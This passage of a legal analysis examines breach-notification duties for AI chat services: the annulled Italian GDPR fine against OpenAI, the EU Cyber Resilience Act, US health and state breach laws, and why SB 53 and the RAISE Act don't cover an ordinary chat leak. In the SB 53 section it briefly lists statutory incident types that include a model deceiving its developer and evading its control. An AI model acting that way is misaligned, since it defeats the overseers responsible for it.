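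Earlier in the case, the Garante also argued that by writing to users, OpenAI had in effect admitted that the risk was high. OpenAI replied that it considered the risk low and had written voluntarily. The final finding on Article 33 doesn't depend on the letters. If it did, vendors would have a reason to tell their users less.

The regulator announced a fine of €15 million on 20 December 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called it the first fine for generative AI under the GDPR. The missing notification accounted for €320,000, about 2% of the total. Another €9 million was for failures over the legal basis for training, privacy information and age checks, and €5.68 million was for not properly carrying out an information campaign the regulator had ordered.

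The Garante rated the notification failure as minor because few Italians were potentially affected, OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly, and it had told one authority. The regulator also counted in OpenAI's favour that the exposed data was of an ordinary kind, unlike medical data such as blood test results.

OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision. The court held that the Garante had started the case lawfully but should have transferred it to Ireland after the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024.

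The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations already complete by that date, such as a missed notification. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which says that changes of establishment matter "mainly" for continuing violations. The Tribunale di Roma answered that "mainly" does not mean "only". It added that a court would otherwise have to examine the violations before it could tell which authority was entitled to judge them.

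The essay *Establish, Then Escape*, on the European Law Blog, argues that this reasoning is unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap during product launches. The concern is fair, because a company could break the rules at launch, open an office in another EU country during the investigation and have the case moved there. But the move doesn't make the violation lawful, and the new lead authority can still pursue it.

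The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten arguments, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken Article 33. The fine and the finding no longer have legal force, but OpenAI has not been cleared. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court's full reasoning became public on 28 May. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the Garante's decision had disappeared from the regulator's website before the judgment. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis dated 17 June, mentions no appeal and presumes that the Irish authority will take up the remaining questions.

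If the same breach happened now, notifying Ireland alone would normally be correct. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring notices to authorities only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. Under that proposal, OpenAI might not have to notify any authority of a breach it rated as low risk. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm still treated the outcome as open.

### When an app brings the servers into scope

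The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can require a report even if no personal data has leaked. It applies to manufacturers that supply "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software, on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. They must also inform affected users.

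A chat service that people use only through a browser is generally not such a product. The act's introductory recitals leave software as a service to NIS2, a separate EU directive on network security. But the act counts remote data processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the processing software and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. The ChatGPT and Claude apps can't answer a question without their vendors' servers, so the act appears to cover those servers as part of the apps. The recitals give a similar example, a mobile app that depends on a database service developed by the app's manufacturer.

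Even then, an ordinary leak may not be reportable. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without permission. Nobody exploited anything when ChatGPT mixed up chat titles in 2023, and Parameter's researchers acted in good faith.

The rule on severe incidents is less clear. It covers an incident that can harm a product's ability to protect sensitive or important data, which seems to fit B's blood test. But the recitals describe severe incidents as those affecting how a manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its product, such as when an attacker inserts malicious code into an update. A vendor could use that description to argue that the rule doesn't cover a misdelivered reply. Sending the early warning would be safer and takes little effort.

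### Health data and breach laws in the United States

In the US, the rules for B's blood test results depend on who held them. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers health insurers, most healthcare providers and the companies that handle patient data for them. If B pastes her results into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA normally doesn't protect that copy. If her hospital uses a chat service under a HIPAA contract, the vendor must report a breach to the hospital, and the hospital must tell B without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach.

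The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Health Breach Notification Rule covers some services outside HIPAA. It applies to personal health records, which are electronic records of a person's health information that can draw on several sources and are managed mainly for that person. Unauthorised disclosure counts as a breach even if no one hacked the company. The company must tell the people affected within 60 days and, if there are at least 500 of them, notify the FTC at the same time.

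An ordinary chat history that mentions an illness fits this definition poorly, although memory and connected apps strengthen the argument that the definition applies. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI announced in January 2026, fits much better because it lets users connect medical records and wellness apps.

Every state also has its own breach law, and most of these laws protect only listed kinds of data. California's law covers a person's name together with an item such as a social security number, a full payment card number with its security code, or medical information. Since January 2026, companies have generally had to notify affected Californians within 30 days of discovering a breach.

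If B lives in California, the leak of her named results probably requires a notice. The vendor might argue that A never "acquired" the data, which the law requires before a notice is due, because the service only displayed it to her. That argument is weak when the text is in her chat history and she can copy it. If the results had shown only B's clinic and date of birth, California's law probably wouldn't apply, even if a neighbour could identify her. The GDPR would still apply to such data.

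The billing details exposed in the March 2023 breach included only the last four digits of card numbers, so they don't appear to meet California's definition. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the main dispute was over which authorities OpenAI had to notify.

### Why the new AI safety laws don't cover an ordinary leak

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. A vendor that has sent B's medical results to a stranger might seem to have had one. The law defines four kinds:

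| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Does a leak of B's results qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or injury | No. The leak exposed a conversation, not the weights |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The harm is far too small and of the wrong kind |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No. The service delivered text to the wrong person |
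| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | No. The model deceived nobody |

"Catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires a specific act by the model, such as helping someone make a weapon capable of causing mass casualties, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

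A larger or more harmful leak wouldn't change the result. Even if a leaked chat told B's violent former partner where she lived and he injured her, nobody would have accessed the model's weights or lost control of the model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents. After amendments in 2026, its definition of a reportable incident closely follows California's. The version legislators first passed also listed a critical failure of technical controls, which could describe broken isolation between users. But such a failure counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Neither version would have required developers to report an ordinary cross-user leak.

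These laws deal with disasters, and it makes sense to leave privacy breaches to privacy law. But the term "critical safety incident" could mislead the public. From 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report, and that summary could list none for a year in which a chat service sent thousands of medical records to strangers.
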